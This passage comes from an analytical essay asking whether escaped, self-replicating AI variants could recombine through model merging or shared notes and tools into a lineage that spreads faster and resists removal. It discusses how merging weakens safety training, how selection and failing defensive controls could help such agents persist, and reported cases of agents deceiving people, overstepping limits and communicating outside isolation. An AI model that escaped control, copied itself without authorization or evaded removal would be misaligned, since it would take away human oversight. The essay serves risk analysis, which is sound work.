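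Merging removed less of the narrow bad advice than of the broad misalignment. In one merge that was 40% harmless model, 37% of the bad medical advice remained, compared with only 10% of the broad misalignment. A developer who tested the merged model only for general misbehaviour could therefore miss the bad advice that the parent model had been trained to give.

Merging can weaken the effects of safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged fine-tuned chat models with their base models, much like a backcross. Scores on a test of toxic language fell to around the base's level, while scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that this adds no new risk, since the base is already public. This argument is reasonable for a merge between a model and its base, but it doesn't cover merges with an unsafe third model.

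Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Hammoud and colleagues generate examples of safe behaviour and include them when optimizing the merge, so that safety counts as one of the skills to preserve.
- *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) merges a fine-tuned model with its earlier self, which recovers some of the safety lost in fine-tuning without needing new safety data.
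- Ma and colleagues estimate which directions of change in the weights affect refusal, then remove that part of an incoming model's changes. They acknowledge that this can't repair a base that was already weak.

All of these depend on the person doing the merging wanting a safe model.

### The family trees of open-weight models

Most open-weight models have one parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the recorded ancestry of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Some lines ran for nearly 40 generations. Merges were much rarer than other kinds of descent. Ma and colleagues put the number of merges on public sites in the tens of thousands. According to Gilestro, Hugging Face alone had more than three million models by 2026, so merges probably make up no more than about 3% of models.

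Merged models have been far more prominent among the top performers than among models overall. In 2024, Akiba and colleagues described a leading public ranking of open models as dominated by merges. This looks like the over-representation that biologists have failed to establish for invasive hybrids, but the evidence has a similar weakness. People choose good models to merge, and many tune their merges to the tests used in the ranking. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that merging improves models in general.

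Laufer and colleagues also studied inheritance, though only in models with a single parent. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to be more like each other than like the parent. Developers must be changing models in similar directions, because random changes would produce the opposite pattern. Descendants tended to have more permissive licences than their ancestors, even where the original terms may not have allowed the change. They also supported fewer languages, usually keeping English, and their documentation was about half as long.

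These findings come from the descriptions that developers post with their models, not from weights or behaviour, so they show more about how people label and adapt models than about what the models inherit. Other studies examine the models themselves. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) uses family links to help predict performance, including among 143 relatives of a single base model. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compares the pictures made by 18 image generators, five of them merges. Closer relatives made more similar pictures, with a correlation of 0.46 between distance in the family tree and difference in output. A model's output can therefore give some clue to its unrecorded ancestry.

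## Could escaped AI variants recombine into a more aggressive lineage?

So far, people have chosen which models to merge and could delete any result they disliked. Recombination would be much harder to manage among escaped AI systems, meaning those that run and copy themselves outside anyone's control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this rogue replication and describes a population that sustains itself without authorization. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a complete copy as one that includes the model's weights, its application code and the software environment it runs in.

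A more aggressive lineage would be better than its parents at acquiring resources, such as computing power, and at persisting when people tried to remove it. It would not have to be hostile. The Africanized bees' stinging probably contributed little to their spread.

The argument that recombination could produce such a lineage has five premises:

1. Several AI variants that differ from one another escape.
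2. They can exchange parts that their copies inherit, such as weights, add-on modules, stored memory, instructions or tools.
3. Some combinations spread better than every parent.
4. Something selects these combinations and keeps them.
5. Defenders don't remove them first.

The argument works only if all five are true. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but if each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about 33% (0.8^5).

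No known publication compares recombining AI variants to hybrid invaders. The closest is TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, whose headline refers to how AI might adapt, not to hybridization.

### Escape

No AI system is publicly known to have established a self-sustaining population outside human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that models could not reliably complete some of the steps this would require, such as passing identity checks to rent cloud computers. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that agents had copied themselves between machines in a controlled evaluation. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, compared two earlier studies with conflicting results and found that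 neither had demonstrated sustained replication against realistic obstacles.

An agent that copies itself in a test may never establish itself outside it, just as a seed that sprouts in a greenhouse may never establish in the wild. It is also unclear whether agents would try to escape. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, judged in November 2025 that one of OpenAI's coding models posed little risk of rogue replication, though developers have since released much more capable models. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of none that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

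However, an agent could escape without acting on its own initiative if a person released it deliberately. In Brazil, people handed out some African queen bees and lost others by accident. Although the philosopher Maarten Boudry criticizes evolutionary arguments about AI risk, he finds it plausible that self-replicating AI will eventually get loose through accident or malice (*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*).

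Even then, one escaped system that copied itself exactly would be like Europe's single clone of Japanese knotweed, and crossing its copies would produce nothing new. The first premise therefore also requires separate releases of different models, or copies that change after they escape. Many variants of open-weight models are available, so this may be a smaller obstacle than the first escape.

### What could they exchange?

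An agent's copies can inherit more than its weights. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, gives the example of a coding agent that copies itself to work on a large task. Each copy starts with its parent's instructions and working notes, and can revise them. An agent could also pass on tools (programs it knows how to run) or adapters (small sets of added weights that adjust a base model).

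Weights are the hardest part to exchange. Merging usually requires parent models that share a base model, and an adapter made for one model generally won't work on another. An agent running on a company's servers may not have access to its own weights. Notes, instructions and tools are easier to exchange, since any sufficiently capable agent can use them.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, shared messages and files and together achieved things that none could have achieved alone. They exchanged information, not weights, and an agent's copies inherit such information only if the agent passes it on.

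Recombining would be a small step for agents that could already copy themselves, because a new copy can start with a file that an unrelated agent wrote. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have compared this borrowing to bacteria picking up resistance genes from other bacteria, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. They also list model merges and adapters among the ways AI systems could preserve and recombine useful changes.

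Borrowing one tool or a page of notes is closer to adaptive introgression than to forming a new hybrid lineage. The fungus behind the second pandemic of Dutch elm disease similarly acquired a few useful genes from its predecessor. The second premise is therefore fairly plausible for notes and tools, but there is no evidence of agents merging their weights outside human control.

### Could a combination spread better than every parent?

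Some merged models score higher on tests than any of their parents. In *Darwin Family*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) report that merging models improved reasoning without further training. *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) evolved populations of up to 40 models and produced some that beat the best starting model.

But these tests measure how well a model answers questions, and a better reasoner won't necessarily spread faster. It might spread more slowly if it needs more computing power. Similarly, a hybrid plant can make more seed than its parents without its population growing any faster. The merged models that beat specialist models at reasoning also lost most of the tool specialist's advantage, and an escaped agent would probably depend on tools.

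Combining abilities could still make a large difference, because spreading takes several steps and failure at any of them stops it. Suppose an agent must find computing power and then avoid removal long enough to copy itself. One variant succeeds at the first step 80% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, while another has the opposite strengths. Each completes both steps only 8% of the time. If every agent makes ten attempts, an agent of either variant leaves an average of 0.8 successors, so both populations shrink.

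A combination with the better ability at each step would succeed 64% of the time and leave 6.4 successors on average. Even a blend halfway between the parents would succeed about 20% of the time and leave two. Like weedy beet, neither would need any ability that its parents lacked. The example assumes that the abilities combine without interfering, but in merged models they often do interfere.

Variants might also help each other without combining. Cadotte proves mathematically that two lineages can each decline in isolation but grow exponentially when they interact. Suppose members of each lineage leave an average of 0.8 successors on their own and 1.1 when the other lineage is present. Starting from 100 agents, each lineage would fall to about 11 in ten generations alone, but rise to about 259 alongside the other. Testing each variant separately would miss this danger. The possibility of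 such cooperation also weakens the case that recombination matters, since cooperation could give agents much of the same benefit.

No experiment seems to have tested whether a recombined AI lineage spreads better than all its parents. Researchers could safely run such a test only in a closed simulation, which might leave out the obstacles that matter most in the real world.

### Natural selection or domestication?

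The fourth premise nearly follows from the first three. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants propagate faster than others. Escaped variants that exchanged heritable parts and spread at different rates would meet all three.

Selection of this kind has already happened in simple software. In Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, with no preset measure of success. Parasites evolved that relied on nearby programs for the resource-intensive parts of copying, and their hosts evolved resistance. But Ray built Tierra for programs to replicate in, whereas an escaped AI system would have to find computers to run on, and their owners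 wouldn't want it there.

Theorists mainly disagree about whether ordinary AI development already resembles natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argued that competition among companies and armed forces would favour AI agents that deceive people and gain power. Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that the process is closer to domestication, because people decide which systems survive and mostly want obedient and helpful ones. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise expects people to decide, at least at first, which lineages get computing power.

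In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. They think current development is moving towards ecosystem scenarios. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry answers that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, whose different tastes made them less likely to converge on one dangerous type. He may be right about convergence, but many breeders with different aims would also produce the variety that recombination needs.

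Müller and colleagues also object that animal breeders chose traits such as milk yield, which don't help an animal escape control, while AI developers select for intelligence, which might. Boudry points out that chess programs became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak, though, because a chess program can only play chess, while many current agents can write and run code.

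The two sides also disagree about testing. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders relied on behaviour for millennia without knowing about genes. But domestication offers little protection if the animals escape before they are tame, as Kerr's bees did.

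Müller and colleagues also cite two self-copying tests as signs that the threat is close. The October review of loss-of-control evidence rated one of them as only weak evidence, because the test didn't include every step of replication. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose measuring whether an AI deployment has what it needs to evolve, so that regulators would know when to step in.

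Much of this dispute is about whether AI will escape, not what would happen afterwards. Boudry agrees that natural selection among AI systems outside human control would be dangerous, but thinks selfish drives would take thousands of generations or more to evolve. However, a lineage can be aggressive, in the sense of spreading and persisting well, without such drives, and selection among existing variants can be fast. If 1% of a population leaves 1.5 times as many copies per member as the rest, its share reaches 37% after ten generations and 97% after 20. Cadotte shows that selection can therefore raise a population's average rate of unauthorized copying above a safe limit even if no individual agent changes its behaviour.

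*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, emphasizes that AI systems could also improve faster than organisms because they can pass on what they learn. An organism's offspring inherit its genes but not its experience.

### Would defenders remove them first?

Escaped systems are fairly easy to shut down inside data centres but much harder to shut down once they have spread to personal computers, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that if someone steals or publishes a model's weights, it is extremely difficult to verify that nobody has made further copies. Someone who later runs a stored copy could restart a population that defenders thought they had eliminated.

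Boudry expects an arms race in which neither side wins permanently. He argues that people have fought computer viruses for decades without a catastrophe, and that well-behaved AI systems could help hunt down escaped ones. Müller and colleagues worry that any imperfect control would favour the variants best at evading it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Both could be right, since computer viruses evade particular defences but have caused only limited harm. But escaped agents that could redesign themselves might be harder for defenders to keep up with than ordinary viruses.

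Even effective removal can fail if new agents keep escaping. Suppose each escaped agent leaves *r* successors per generation, where *r* is less than 1, and *s* new agents escape each generation. The population doesn't disappear but settles at

*s* / (1 − *r*).

With ten new escapes per generation and *r* = 0.8, the number at large levels off at 50 agents. If the authorized population keeps growing and producing more escapes, that number can grow without limit, as Cadotte shows. Rainbow trout genes persisted in cutthroat trout streams for a similar reason. As with the trout, defenders would have to cut off the source as well as remove the escapees.

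Cadotte also finds that alternating between two controls can fail even when each works alone. In a hypothetical population with two types of agent, each agent of the first type leaves two of the second type under one control, and agents of the second type leave none. The other control has the reverse effect. Either control alone wipes out the population within two generations, but if defenders alternate them, a population that starts with the first type can double every generation. Real controls are unlikely to undermine each other this completely, but defenders should still test them in the order they plan to use them.

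Defenders could prevent most recombination without eliminating every escaped agent. If two variants meet at random, removing 90% of each reduces their meetings by 99%. This would help less if the agents left notes and tools in a shared place, because they wouldn't have to be running at the same time to exchange them.

Both sides of the debate support prevention. Boudry endorses Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. They also want people to approve each replication and review the origins of adapters and merges. Such rules could prevent accidental escapes and make it harder for dangerous combinations to spread through legitimate channels, but they wouldn't stop someone who ignored them.

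### How AI systems differ from organisms

AI agents could recombine more efficiently than organisms in several ways. An agent could choose partners with the abilities it lacked, as the mate-choice algorithm of Abrantes and colleagues does, whereas a cordgrass plant receives whatever pollen the wind brings. The agent could also test combinations as quickly as developers do now and copy a successful one exactly. Knotweed can clone a good combination too, but it can't choose which genes to combine.

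On the other hand, AI agents need computing power, which is expensive and usually belongs to someone who will notice if it goes missing. Making and testing combinations would use some of the power they need to copy themselves. Suppose an escaped population grows by 50% per generation when it uses all its computing power for copying. If it diverts a fifth of that power to testing combinations, its growth falls to 40%. To regain its original growth rate while still searching, it would need to find a combination that copies itself 25% more efficiently. The tests might also attract defenders' attention.

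Ordinary training is also an alternative to recombination. Merging takes little computing power, but training can produce abilities that merging does not, as in the experiment on finding another model's secret word. An agent with enough computing power to train might do better to learn a missing skill than to look for another model that has it.

The simplest alternative to recombination is to copy the best single model. Unlike a plant that reproduces only by crossing, an escaped agent could copy the best variant it found and replace it whenever a developer released a better open-weight model. A lineage that did this might outgrow one that devoted computing power to crosses, especially if it could still borrow other agents' notes and tools.
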